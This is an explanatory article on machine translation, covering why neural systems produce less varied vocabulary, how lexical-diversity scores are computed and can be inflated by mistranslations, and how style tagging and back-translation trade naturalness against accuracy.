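# How Training Translation Systems for Varied, Natural Wording Can Cost Them Meaning

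## Why machine translations use a poorer vocabulary, and how translations are judged

Machine translation software turns text in one language, the source, into text in another, the target. Most systems today are neural networks that learn from large collections of sentences paired with human translations. Their output tends to use fewer different words than human writing does, so researchers have looked for ways to train systems to produce more varied and more natural wording. Because a measure of variety doesn't reflect whether the words are right, this training can lead to translations that use a wider vocabulary but lose some of the source's meaning.

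Lexical diversity is the usual term for how varied a text's vocabulary is. Naturalness is how closely a translation resembles text originally written in the target language. Accuracy, a separate quality, is how fully and correctly a translation conveys the meaning of its source.

### How a system chooses its words

A neural system writes a translation one word, or one fragment of a word, at a time. At each step it takes in the source sentence and whatever it has produced so far, and gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with what a human translator actually wrote and adjusts the network to make the human's words more probable. Lai, Ploeger and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation*, who worked with English novels and their Dutch translations, give the quantity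 that training tries to make small:

loss = −(1/m) · Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x)

Here x is the source sentence, yᵢ is the i-th word of the human translation, and m is the number of words in that translation. Minimising this loss does not reward giving common words more probability than their real share. Suppose translators render an English word one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time, and the context doesn't indicate which they will use. The loss is lowest when the system gives the two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

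The problem arises when the system has to choose one translation. The standard procedure is beam search, which *Beam Search Strategies for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) describes as building the sentence from left to right, keeping a fixed number of candidates at each step, and ending with something close to the most probable sentence overall. In the 60/40 case, a procedure that always takes the likelier option will use the first word all 100 times and never use the second.

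The alternative is sampling, which draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, so the second word would still appear about 40 times. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared sampling with beam search on German-to-English translation. With sampling, the system produced "she" in 35% of the cases where the human translation had it, and "her" in 33%. With beam search, the figures were 4% and 2%, because male pronouns were more common in the training data. The comparison is a little uneven because the researchers gave the beam-search system only a third of one pass through the data, to match the two set-ups on overall quality. But their fully trained systems also favored the more common gender.

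Luo, Cherry and Foster (2024), in *To Diverge or Not to Diverge*, offer cleaner evidence, though about sentence structure and not vocabulary. They measured how unpredictable the grammatical pattern of a translation is, given the pattern in the source. For English to French, human translators scored 2.23 and beam search 1.84. When the researchers sampled from the very same models, the output was at least as varied as the human translations. The models had learned the variety, and the search threw it away. (Some of the excess over human variety probably comes from label smoothing, a training technique that deliberately spreads a little probability over unlikely words.)

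Developers accept this because search produces translations that score higher. Roberts and colleagues found that switching a fully trained system from sampling to search raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, by 14 points.

### How much vocabulary goes missing

Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019), in *Lost in Translation*, measured the loss of vocabulary. They trained a phrase-based statistical system (the technology that preceded neural networks), a recurrent neural network and a Transformer (the design most later systems share) on about 1.5 million sentence pairs each for English–French and English–Spanish. The pairs came from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. Each system then translated both new sentences and the sentences it had been trained on. The second test is more informative because unfamiliar material cannot explain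 a loss there.

On new English–French sentences, the human translations scored 124.2 on MTLD, a diversity score that rises the longer a text runs before its words start to repeat. The Transformer scored 119.0, the statistical system 113.9 and the recurrent network 106.1. The loss looks much larger in a plain count of missing words. The French training text held roughly 131,000 distinct words, and nearly 88,000 of the uncommon ones never appeared when the Transformer translated that same material. Much of that figure may come from a deliberate decision to have the neural systems handle only whole words, whereas normal practice is to split rare words into fragments that can be reassembled. In Spanish translations of "picture", every system used "imagen", already the most common choice among humans, even more often than humans did, and the rarest alternatives disappeared.

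Two years later, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, repeated the test on training sentences, using systems that could split words into fragments. The loss shrank but did not go away. The human text was richer than the machine output on all nine of their measures, which covered vocabulary, choice among synonyms and variety of word endings. In French, the thousand most common words made up 79.8% of the human text and 82.0% of the Transformer's. The share of words outside the most common two thousand fell from 13.6% to just under 11.8%, a drop of about one-seventh.

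In one example, the human French text contained the feminine "présidente" 1,490 times, while the Transformer wrote it 617 times and the recurrent network 291 times. English "president" does not mark gender, so a system with no other clue defaults to the more common masculine form. Where the person was a woman, the masculine form is a mistranslation, and using "présidente" instead would improve both accuracy and diversity.

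The human side of Europarl mixes speeches given in French with translations into French. The gap therefore measures how the systems differ from their own training material, and we can infer little directly from it about French as French authors write it. The more diverse systems also tended to score better on quality, but that correlation comes from three designs that nobody had tried to make more diverse, so it may not hold when somebody does.

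### Translationese, and whether language models still show it

Human translations also differ from text originally written in the target language. In 1986 the linguist Martin Gellerstam described these differences, known as translationese, in Swedish novels translated from English. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) repeats one of his classic examples. English often pairs an adjective with an empty noun, as in "a silly thing happened". The more natural Swedish wording is *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened"), but the word-for-word version, *en fånig sak hände*, is more common in translations from English. It keeps the meaning but sounds less like a sentence originally written in Swedish.

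Original text is text first written in the target language. Human translation tends to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional. Machine translation has its own patterns, which Vanmassenhove and colleagues call machine translationese. A "more natural" machine translation can therefore mean one closer to human translation or one closer to original text, and Lai and colleagues treat these as separate training targets.

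The 2019 and 2021 findings predate the large language models that now do much of the world's translation. These models use a richer vocabulary than dedicated translation systems. In *Decoding Machine Translationese in English-Chinese News*, Kong and Macken (2025) found that six of them, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from late 2024, scored higher on MTLD than five dedicated neural systems. Kunz and colleagues counted the distinct words per hundred in Swedish translations of 600 subtitle sentences. A human translator scored 35.0, GPT-5 scored 34.8, and OPUS-MT, an older neural system, scored 33.0. However, the comparison is biased in favor of GPT-5 over OPUS-MT because the annotator had picked sentences where OPUS-MT showed translationese.

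The other traits have persisted more. In Kong and Macken's test, simple classifiers told original Chinese news from language-model translations 98.7% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the older systems. Some of that may reflect differences between the newspapers, since the Chinese originals came from *People's Daily* and Xinhua and the translations from outlets such as *The Economist* and *The Guardian*. But *Lost in Literalism* (2025) also found substantial translationese in more than 40% of GPT-4's English–Chinese and German–English translations. The widest comparison, *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026), covered 54 target languages and scored how closely each translation follows its source, from 0 (freest) to 1 (most literal). Human translators averaged 0.582, the larger of two Gemma 4 language models 0.594,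 and two older NLLB systems 0.615 and 0.619. So the vocabulary loss looks much smaller in language models than in older systems, and on the Swedish evidence nearly gone, but language models still tend to stay close to the source.

### Who wants more natural output

For some texts, none of this matters much. Vanmassenhove and colleagues concede that specialised material may call for consistency over variety, and a manual is worse if it gives the same valve three names. But people who encounter a language mainly through machine translation may get a distorted picture of it, as Roberts and colleagues point out, and researchers who build test sets from machine-translated text can get inflated results.

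Literature is the main case because a literary translator also has to convey the reading experience. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) counted words with emotional associations in different versions of literary texts and found that human editing of machine drafts generally raised the count, bringing it closer to that of human translation. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) took 106 novels in 16 languages and trained a classifier to separate translated English from original English by grammatical patterns alone. It rated 27.5% of the human-translated paragraphs as closer to original English, against 21.4% for Google Translate and 15.3% for TranslateGemma, a recent translation model built on a language model. The newest system came last, which does not fit well with the idea that language models are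 steadily closing the gap. Age may account for part of the human lead, because the original novels date from 1800 to 1930 and an old human translation will resemble them more than a modern machine translation does.

### How researchers score a translation

Checking accuracy by hand is slow, so most experiments rely on automatic scores. BLEU, the oldest still in wide use, gives a translation a higher score the more short word sequences it shares with a reference, a human translation of the same sentence.

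Instead of counting, COMET uses a multilingual language model trained on human ratings to predict how good a translation is, given the source and a reference. Higher scores are better. CometKiwi is a variant that needs only the source and the translation, which makes it useful for comparing human translators with machines. MetricX is also a learned score, but it estimates error, so lower is better. The 2024 version runs from 0 for the best translations to 25 for the worst. Learned scores generally track human opinion better than BLEU does, though a system trained to improve one can raise its score without translating better.

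In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained evaluators mark each error in a translation, assign it a type from a fixed scheme with seven main categories, and give it penalty points. The points are added up to give an overall score. MQM is expensive, but it shows what kinds of errors a translation contains as well as how bad they are overall.

Scores that use a reference can undervalue natural translations, because a sentence usually has many good translations and the reference is only one of them. If the reference has "imagen" and the system writes "fotografía", BLEU gives no credit for the word even where it fits perfectly. The reference is also a translation, with translationese of its own, so a system that learns to write like an original author moves away from the reference. Luo and colleagues note that scores based on word overlap are more likely to penalise diverse translations.

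Fu and Nederhof (2021), in *Automatic Classification of Human Translation and Machine Translation*, warn that such scores may confuse being different from a human translation with being bad. To test how much BLEU depends on the reference's vocabulary, they took Google Translate output from Czech, German and Russian into English and replaced rare words in the references with more common, similar words. BLEU fell by 0.03 for every language, although the machine translations had not changed. For Czech, it fell from 0.42 to 0.39, then rose to 0.46 when the researchers simplified the machine translations as well. The experiment does not isolate vocabulary perfectly, because the substitutes were not always true synonyms and so made the references somewhat worse as translations. Even so, it shows that when a system has been moving toward freer wording, a drop in BLEU may mean that it has lost meaning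 or that it has found a good phrase the reference does not contain.

### Two ways to raise variety

Variety is ambiguous in the same way. Sampling is the simplest way to increase it, and Marmonier and colleagues tried it on the larger NLLB system. The system's literality score fell from 0.615 to 0.583, practically the human level, but its average MetricX error rose from 6.9 to 13.3. The researchers scored literality only on translations that passed a quality threshold, so some of the added freedom was real, but sampling also produced many bad translations.

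A system can raise its score on a formula that counts distinct words by choosing better words or by choosing wrong ones. In an example from Kunz and colleagues, OPUS-MT translated "this dope watch", where "dope" is slang for stylish, as *den här knarkklockan*, "this drug watch". They suggest *den här fräna klockan*, with an adjective that means cool or stylish. Both translations contain an uncommon word, so the formula gives them the same credit.

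## How lexical-diversity scores are computed, and why errors can raise them

Several formulas for lexical diversity are in use, including the one that scores "drug watch" the same as a correct translation. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2025) notes that there is no standard method. Researchers therefore usually report several scores, and six recur in research on translation. These six count different things, but none measures whether a word is correct.

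### Counting distinct words

Every occurrence of a word in a text is a token, and each distinct word is a type. "The cat saw the dog" has five tokens and four types, because "the" occurs twice. The type-token ratio (TTR) is the number of types divided by the number of tokens, here 0.8. A higher ratio means a more varied text. Most experiments treat every word form as its own type, so "look" and "looked" count as two. Languages with many word endings therefore tend to get higher ratios, and we learn little by comparing the ratios of two languages.

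The ratio ignores how the repetition is spread. Yule's I takes account of it. Lai and colleagues give the formula as:

Yule's I = V² / (Σ i² · f(i) − V)

V is the number of types, and f(i) is the number of types that occur exactly i times. Because the formula squares i, one heavily repeated word lowers the score more than several words that each occur twice.

A text of 20 tokens with ten words that occur once, three that occur twice and one that occurs four times has 14 types. Its type-token ratio is 14/20, or 0.70. The sum in Yule's formula is (1 × 10) + (4 × 3) + (16 × 1) = 38, and the score is 196 / (38 − 14), or about 8.2.

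Replacing two of the four uses of the most frequent word with two words that appear nowhere else in the text leaves twelve words that occur once and four that occur twice, which makes 16 types and a ratio of 0.80. The sum falls to 12 + 16 = 28, and Yule's I rises to 256 / (28 − 16), or about 21.3. If the repeated word was "house", both scores rise by the same amount whether the new words are near-synonyms, such as "home" and "building", or unrelated words, such as "river" and "table".

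### The effect of length

The ratio falls as a text grows, because writers reuse words. Kunz and colleagues got a ratio of 0.350 for the human translator in their study of 600 Swedish subtitle sentences. In *A Natural Diet*, Freitag, Vilar and colleagues (2022) got 0.118 for human translations of news into German, measured on about half of a 25,000-sentence collection. Vanmassenhove and colleagues got 0.003 for the French side of Europarl, which has more than 40 million words. The languages differ too, but most of the drop comes from length.

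In the form given above, Yule's I is more sensitive to text length than the ratio, although Vanmassenhove and colleagues describe it as more resilient. If we repeat the original 20-word text once, to make 40 words, the ratio halves to 0.35, while Yule's I drops from 8.2 to 1.4. In long texts, Yule's I behaves roughly like the square of the ratio. Between the German news and the French parliamentary text, the ratio falls by a factor of 39 and Yule's I by a factor of about 1,500, which is close to 39 squared. Yule's original measure, K, is more resilient because it uses the total number of words where this version uses the number of distinct words.

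MTLD, the "measure of textual lexical diversity", handles text length better. *Is MT really lexically less diverse than human translation?* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2020) explains the procedure. A program reads the text from left to right and updates the type-token ratio after every word. When the ratio drops below 0.72, the program counts one segment and restarts the ratio from the next word. It does not count segments of fewer than ten words. Any words left over at the end count as a fraction of a segment, (1 − their ratio) / (1 − 0.72). The score is the total number of words divided by the number of segments. The program then repeats the process from right to left and averages the two scores.

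Suppose a 1,000-word text has nine complete segments and a remainder with a ratio of 0.86. The remainder counts as 0.14/0.28, or half a segment, so the score in that direction is 1,000/9.5, or about 105. Because the tally restarts about every hundred words, a long text doesn't score lower just for being long, which is why Lai and colleagues give MTLD more weight than the ratio or Yule's I.

Because MTLD starts over at each segment, it does not register repetition between segments. A text that repeated one sequence of 100 different words over and over would score 139. The human German translations in Freitag and colleagues' data scored 148.

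### Common words and dictionary options

B1 measures how common a text's words are. It is the percentage of the text's words, counting repeats, that are among the 1,000 most frequent in the language, so a lower figure suggests a richer vocabulary. Vanmassenhove and colleagues adapted it from research on language learners, in which less proficient writers relied more on the most frequent words. They took their list of frequent words from the systems' training data because a ready-made list might not have suited the texts well.

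With a fixed list, B1 does not systematically rise or fall with text length, though it is noisier for short texts. It ignores repetition, so a writer could improve it by using the same rare word in every sentence. In the 20-word example, B1 would fall by ten percentage points if the repeated word was on the list and the two new words were not, and any other strings of letters missing from the list would have the same effect.

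The last two measures concern source words that have several possible translations. Vanmassenhove and colleagues reduced all words to their dictionary forms, looked up each noun, verb and adjective in the English source in a bilingual dictionary, and counted how often each listed translation appeared in the output. The dictionary listed nine Spanish translations for "look". The Transformer's output contained "mirar" (look at) 4,002 times, "esperar" (wait, hope) 3,302 times, "buscar" (look for) 2,814 times, "parecer" (seem) 1,144 times, "dar" (give) 977 times, "vistazo" (glance) 182 times and "aspecto" (appearance) 46 times. The other two, "ojeada" and "mirada" (both nouns for a look or glance), never appeared.

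Primary translation frequency (PTF) is the share of the most frequent option, here 4,002 out of 12,467, or 32%. The published score is the average of this share over all the source words. CDU, short for "cosine distance from uniform", compares the whole set of counts with one in which every option is equally frequent:

CDU = 1 − Σcⱼ / (√k · √Σcⱼ²)

Here cⱼ is the count for option j and k is the number of options. Equal counts give 0, and the counts for "look" give about 0.32. For both measures, lower means more varied. Short texts score as less varied than they should, because if a single option has appeared just once, its share is 100%.

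PTF and CDU use the source text only to decide which words to look up, so they don't measure whether a translation is accurate. The program counts "esperar" wherever it appears in the output, whether or not the English sentence had "look" in it. Most of those 3,302 uses probably translate "hope" or "expect".

Mistranslations can therefore improve both scores. Suppose the system had replaced 1,000 uses of "mirar" with a nonsense word that is not in the dictionary. "Esperar" would become the most frequent option, with 3,302 uses out of 11,467. PTF would improve from 32% to 29%, and CDU from 0.32 to 0.30.

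Even without errors, it is unclear how low these two scores should be. Vanmassenhove and colleagues say the ideal distribution is almost certainly not uniform, because some translations of a word fit more often than others. In Freitag and colleagues' German data, original text had a slightly higher CDU (0.386) than human translation (0.378), so word choices were spread less evenly in the more natural text.

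### Errors that count as variety

A good translator gets a high lexical-diversity score by choosing apt synonyms, but Brglez and Vintar (2022), in *Lexical Diversity in Statistical and Neural Machine Translation*, show how a system can score even higher without doing so. They compared published Slovenian translations of a printer manual, a cookbook and a novel with the output of three systems, two from Google and one from Microsoft. On the novel, the human translation had an MTLD of 148, while the systems scored 159, 176 and 178. Judged by these scores alone, all three systems would seem to have a richer vocabulary than the human translator.

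Mistranslations can make a system's wording look more varied. The cookbook mentions a food processor 105 times. The human translator used two terms for it, one of them 102 times. Google's neural system used 14, including mistranslations such as the Slovenian words for "tomato" and "washing machine". The most frequent term's share, which PTF measures, is 97% for the human and 50% for the system, so the system looks far more varied.

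In the novel, where characters grin 38 times, the same system's most frequent translation of "grin" was a verb that means to grind or sharpen. It left the English word untranslated four times and produced several verbs that do not exist in Slovenian, such as *zgriniti*. These systems are several years old, and current ones make fewer mistakes of this kind. But the formulas have not changed, so such mistakes would still raise the scores.

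Words copied from the source are a particular problem, since a foreign word is nearly always a new type. Vanmassenhove and colleagues replaced the words that their statistical system did not know with a single placeholder, so that copies could not inflate its scores. Junczys-Dowmunt did something similar for more than 180 systems from the 2019 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. He replaced copied words with a placeholder and, in translations into English, also replaced words that hardly ever occur in a huge collection of English news.

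The clean-up made little difference for German and Chinese into English, where MTLD scores before and after it correlated at 0.95 or higher. For Lithuanian into English, the correlation was −0.39, so systems that had scored higher for diversity tended to score lower once the noise was removed. A few weak systems caused most of the change, including one that seems to have produced a lot of Gujarati.

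Even the cleaned scores correlated only weakly with human judgments of quality, at about 0.12 for the ratio and 0.21 for MTLD. This is better evidence than the link between diversity and quality in Vanmassenhove and colleagues' three systems. The clean-up could not catch mistranslations that are real words, such as "tomato" for "food processor", and Junczys-Dowmunt deliberately left those to the comparison with human judgments.

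Spelling can also raise the scores. Freitag and colleagues noticed that their more natural system sometimes wrote *daß*, the spelling of *dass* ("that") before the German spelling reform. Mixing the two spellings adds one type to a text. Using the old spelling throughout would add no types, but it could still improve B1 if the frequency list contained only the modern form.

Lai and colleagues found two such problems in a single Dutch sentence. One system wrote *algemeene*, an old spelling of *algemene* ("general"), and translated "community hikes" as *gemeenschapsfietsen*, "community bicycles". Dutch forms new words by joining existing ones, so a system can easily produce a compound that appears nowhere else in the book and counts as a new type regardless of its meaning.

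Rare words strongly affect these scores. When Fu and Nederhof swapped rare words for more common ones in their human references, the MTLD of those translations fell from about 64 to 43. Their program checked that each replacement had the same part of speech as the original word, but not that it kept the meaning. A program that swapped common words for rare ones could likewise raise the score without checking meaning.

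### The human level as a target

Freitag and colleagues did not try to optimise diversity scores because, if higher diversity were always better, the best translation system would be one that picked words at random. A program that drew from a list of 50,000 equally likely words would rank above every human writer on all six measures. Its first 1,000 words would include about 990 different ones, a ratio of 0.99. It would run for about 35,000 words before the ratio dropped to 0.72, so its MTLD would be about 35,000. Only 2% of its words would come from the most frequent 1,000. In a long enough text, it would use every dictionary option for "look" about equally often, bringing CDU close to zero.

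Human writing stays far below that level because grammatical words recur in every sentence and a text has to keep naming the things it is about. A system's score is best judged by how close it is to the score of human text of the same kind, and it can be too high as well as too low.

Freitag and colleagues' figures for news articles show why the human level is a poor choice of minimum score. All the scores come from test sets published between 2011 and 2020, and the team's baseline system produced the machine translations.

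| Text | German ratio | German MTLD | English ratio | English MTLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.1553 | 169.9 | 0.0835 | 100.3 |
| Human translation | 0.1184 | 148.1 | 0.0878 | 92.5 |
| Machine translation | 0.1028 | 144.1 | 0.0982 | 92.4 |

In German, original text scores highest on both measures, followed by human translation and then machine translation. The human and machine translations are of the same articles, so that comparison is fair. The original German text comes from different articles by German journalists, and subject matter and total length both affect the ratio. Original text scores 31% higher than human translation on the ratio but only 15% higher on MTLD, which depends less on length. The order is probably right, but the ratio may well exaggerate the gap between original text and human translation.

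In English, the two measures disagree. On the ratio, the machine translation is the most varied and the original text the least. On MTLD, original text comes first and the two kinds of translation are practically level. A developer who treated the human ratio as a minimum would conclude that the English system needed no work. To resemble original English on both measures, the system would have to lower its ratio and raise its MTLD. Freitag and colleagues make the same point: on some measures, a system has to move in the supposedly wrong direction to become more natural. (Their own method raised the English ratio further, to 0.1057, while bringing MTLD closer to the level of original text.)

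Human translations are not reliably the most diverse, either. In Junczys-Dowmunt's data, at least one system had a higher cleaned ratio than the human version in 13 of 14 translation directions, all but English to German.

Matching the diversity of human text is therefore a different goal from maximising diversity. If D is the diversity of a system's output and D\* that of comparable human text, matching means minimising the gap |D − D\*|, while maximising means making D as large as possible. Once D reaches D\*, adding more rare words no longer narrows the gap, but it still raises D. When the apt synonyms run out, a system can raise D further only by using words that fit less well. Matching also requires a suitable D\*, taken from text in the same language, of the same kind and of similar length.

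Matching removes the incentive to overshoot, but it does not make a translation accurate. If a good translator's version of the 20-word text had 16 types, a system could reach the same score by inserting two wrong words. Matching several measures makes this harder, because adding enough random words to raise the ratio would also push B1 far below the human level. A few wrong words in an otherwise ordinary text would still go unnoticed, so researchers have to measure accuracy separately.

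## How tagging steers a system toward original-style text

Tagging makes a system's wording more natural without scoring its output for diversity or naturalness. It relies on the mix of two kinds of sentence pair in most training collections. In some pairs, the source sentence is the original and the target sentence is its translation. In others, the target sentence is the original and the source sentence was translated from it. For an English-to-German system, the second kind pairs original German sentences with their English translations. An ordinary system is trained without labels for the two kinds, so it learns a blend of translated and original style.

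### Sorting, tagging, training and requesting

Developers first sort the sentence pairs by which side was written first, which they usually have to estimate because few collections record it. Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019), in *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, trained a classifier to distinguish news articles, which they assumed to be mostly original text, from machine-translated news. Freitag and colleagues trained one language model on original news and another on machine-translated news, then labelled a sentence as original if the first model gave it a sufficiently higher probability than the second. This was correct for about 90% of sentences in a 2018 test set. In their English–German data, 30% of the largest collection of translated web pages counted as original German.

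Next, the developers put a tag in front of each source sentence to indicate whether the target side is original or translated. They then train on all the pairs with the usual loss. When they use the system to translate, they put the "original" tag in front of every source sentence.

Suppose German has two words for the same thing, and original text uses the first 70% of the time while translations use it 20% of the time. Suppose also that 30% of the training pairs are original. An untagged system learns to give the first word a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35, so beam search will usually pick the second. With the "original" tag, the first word's probability rises to 0.7, and beam search will usually pick it.

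Developers could instead discard the pairs with a translated target side, but they would lose most of their data and many topics. German journalists write mainly about what interests German readers, so a system trained only on their sentences might do badly on American local news. Tagging keeps the translated pairs in the training data.

In practice, people want to translate original source text, and the tag steers the system toward original-style output. No training pair has original text on both sides, because a translator produced at least one side of each, so the system has to combine two things that appear only separately in its training data.

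### What a tag can pick up

The system associates a tag with whatever sets the tagged pairs apart, and naturalness may be only part of that. Liao, Shen and Yang (2025), in *Optimal Corpus Aware Training for Neural Machine Translation*, gave each of six English–Chinese collections its own tag. They translated the same test sentences with different tags and scored the results with chrF, which measures how much the short character sequences in a translation overlap with those in a human translation. The score was 42.5 with the tag of a news collection and 33.9 with the tag of a collection mined from Wikipedia.

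In English–German, individual websites also got their own tags. One site's data paired many sentences with the wrong translation, and the system learned to mistranslate when given that site's tag. With that tag, chrF was 10.9, compared with 42.3 for the news tag, and the MetricX error rose from 1.8 to 12.8.

A tag can also reflect topic. Riley and colleagues built two versions of their French classifier. One compared French news with English news machine-translated into French, so the two sets differed in topic as well as style. The other compared French news with the same articles machine-translated into English and back. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the first classifier scored 0.81 at telling original French from human translation, and the second scored 0.68. Some of the first classifier's advantage probably came from recognising topics that the French press covers more often, and a tag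 based on it would also favour those topics.

They also tried sorting pairs by a simple rule based on relative sentence length, and the tag had the opposite of the intended effect. On test sentences whose French side was original, asking for "original" style gave a BLEU score about seven points lower than asking for "translated" style. They call tagging "powerful – and dangerous" when the tag does not match the feature the developer wants.

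### Back-translation

Most original text has never been translated, and back-translation lets developers train on it. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) brought the method to neural systems in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*. To train an English–German system, a developer runs untranslated German sentences through a German–English system. The machine-made English becomes the source side of a new training pair, and the original German becomes the target. The English may be clumsy, but the new system learns to write German from sentences that people wrote. Back-translation raised BLEU by 2.8 to 3.7 points between English and German.

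Back-translation makes output more natural even without tags, because the target sides are mostly original text. In *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019) showed native speakers pairs of Russian translations without the English source. The speakers judged the output of the system trained with back-translation more fluent in 37 of 100 cases, and the other system's in 21. BLEU can miss this kind of improvement. In an example from *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), the reference reads "Let us hope that this is not the case", and a system trained with back-translation loses points for "Hopefully that won't happen".

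Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, tagged the machine-made source sentences so that the system could treat them differently from human-made pairs. The system translated without the tag and did better than one trained with untagged back-translation. Adding the tag at translation time lowered average BLEU for English to German from 33.2 to 30.3.

Some of that drop may reflect freer wording. Riley and colleagues found that using the back-translation tag raised BLEU from 47.5 to 49.8 on sentences whose French reference was original text, so the tag works roughly as an "original text" tag. In *Probing Tasks for Noised Back-Translation*, Spring (2020) found that the tag also made the vocabulary more varied.

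But the tag also made the system copy more source words into its translations. A back-translation system sometimes copies a German word into its English output, so the same word appears on both sides of the training pair. In Caswell and colleagues' data, 11.4% of the target words in back-translated pairs also appeared in the source, compared with 5.9% in human-made pairs. When they translated with the tag, the share in the system's own translations rose from 8.9% to 10.7%, and the share of sentences that came out in English instead of German rose from 1.2% to 2.7%.

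### Does back-translation teach a system to add detail?

Back-translation could also teach a system to add details the source does not mention. Suppose a German sentence describes a fire in a two-storey house, and the English back-translation leaves out "two-storey". Training then rewards the new system for writing "two-storey" when nothing in the English calls for it. After enough such pairs, the system might learn to supply plausible details. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence on it is indirect.

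Back-translation can create the conditions for a system to learn to invent content. Poncelas, Popović and colleagues, in *Combining SMT and NMT Back-Translated Data for Efficient NMT*, cite an earlier finding by Burlot and Yvon that back-translated source sentences are shorter and simpler than real ones and contain fewer rare events. In the worst case, the source is unrelated to the target. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes systems that were trained on data with deliberately mismatched pairs and then used to back-translate a million sentences. Among the 10,000 outputs least similar to their sources, an automatic detector flagged 7,280 as probable hallucinations for one kind of mismatch, but only three for another. The experiment did not include training a new system on the back-translated pairs, so it does not show whether such a system would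 start inventing content.

The closest thing to a test is Poncelas and colleagues' comparison of German–English systems. They started with a million human-translated pairs and added one, two or three million pairs from a neural back-translation system. An automatic tool compared the output with human translations and sorted the differences into types of error. The rate of added words was 4.8 with the original million pairs and rose to 5.0, 5.1 and 5.3 as the back-translated data grew. When the researchers added the same amounts of human-translated data instead, the rate was 4.9, 4.8 and 4.6.

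The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the differences are tiny, and the researchers warn that the tool is not very reliable for this category. The tool may also count a legitimate paraphrase as an addition. Over the same range, omissions fell from 12.0 to about 11 and mistranslations from 29.1 to 27.4, so the system's translations improved overall.

Human ratings are consistent with this. Edunov and colleagues asked professional translators to rate each translation against its source for correctness and completeness. In all four language directions, the translators preferred the systems trained with back-translation, even though BLEU for original source sentences fell in three of the four. If these systems invent details, they don't do it often enough to outweigh the other improvements. However, the translators gave one overall rating without counting additions separately, so a small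 increase in additions could have gone unnoticed.

### A case where meaning improved

Riley and colleagues tested tagging on its own, without back-translation, in an English–French system trained on 41 million pairs. Bilingual native French speakers rated, on a six-point scale, how well each translation conveyed its source. All the source sentences were originally written in English.

| System and requested style | BLEU | Human rating for adequacy |
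|---|---|---|
| Untagged | 43.9 | 4.51 |
| Tagged, "translated" style | 44.6 | 4.67 |
| Tagged, "original" style | 41.5 | 4.72 |

When the researchers requested original style, BLEU fell by 2.4 points but the adequacy rating rose by 0.21, so BLEU alone would have suggested that the system had become less accurate. In a separate comparison, raters who did not see the source found the original-style output more fluent than the untagged system's in 31.9% of cases and less fluent in 26.6%. They often disagreed, so the preference for its fluency is less certain than the gain in adequacy.

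The examples show that a more natural phrase can also be more accurate. For "artfully enough", the untagged system wrote *avec suffisamment d'art*, a word-for-word rendering that is wrong in French. The tagged system wrote *assez habilement*, "skilfully enough".

This result counts against the idea that more natural translations must lose meaning. It is weaker evidence that naturalness helps preserve meaning, because most of the gain also appeared when the same system produced "translated" style. The difference between 4.67 and 4.72 was not statistically significant, so requesting the more natural style did no measurable harm. Training with tags seems to have made the system better in both styles. The researchers suggest this may be because it no longer had to average over two kinds of French.

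Tagging did not have the same success in German, where only about five million sentence pairs were available. Matching the requested style to the style of the reference raised average BLEU from 42.0 to 42.5 in French but lowered it from 34.0 to 33.6 in German. Requesting original style for original English sentences lowered German BLEU by as much as eight points. Raters did not evaluate the German output, so we don't know how much of that drop was lost meaning.

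### A closer look at the errors

Freitag and colleagues later ran the more detailed human evaluation needed for German, covering translation both from and into English. The baseline and the tagged system both used back-translation, so the differences between them come from the combined effect of training with style tags and requesting "original" style. Professional translators marked errors in roughly 1,000 sentences per direction using the MQM method. Each major error added five points, each minor error added one, and each minor punctuation error added 0.1. The score is the average penalty per sentence, so lower is better.

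In this table, each pair of numbers gives major errors first and minor errors second.

| Type of error | Into German, baseline | Into German, tagged | Into English, baseline | Into English, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 44 / 79 | 51 / 26 | 6 / 4 | 9 / 14 |
| Omission | 6 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 6 / 3 | 11 / 12 |
| Addition | 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 4 |
| Left untranslated | 3 / 6 | 8 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
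| Awkward style | 14 / 143 | 7 / 95 | 12 / 119 | 16 / 75 |
| All errors | 113 / 395 | 132 / 275 | 55 / 177 | 75 / 138 |
| Overall score | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The overall score for translation into German improved slightly. Minor mistranslations fell from 79 to 26, while major ones rose from 44 to 51, an increase that could easily be chance. The total penalty for the four accuracy categories (the first four rows) fell from 366 to 341, so accuracy improved a little under the researchers' own weights. But the tagged system would score as less accurate if a major error counted more than about nine times as much as a minor one.

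The loss of accuracy is much clearer in translation into English. Mistranslations rose from 10 to 23, omissions from 9 to 23 and additions from none to 7. The penalty for the same four categories rose from 84 to 147, which outweighed the improvement in style. These counts are also small, but total accuracy errors more than doubled, from 24 to 55, which is less likely to be due to chance.

Native speakers who saw only the translations still preferred the tagged output. They chose it over the baseline by 44.6% to 26.1% for translations into English, and by 33.3% to 25.4% for translations into German. The preference was stronger for English, where accuracy had clearly fallen. This test cannot detect lost meaning, because readers who can't see the source can't notice a missing clause.

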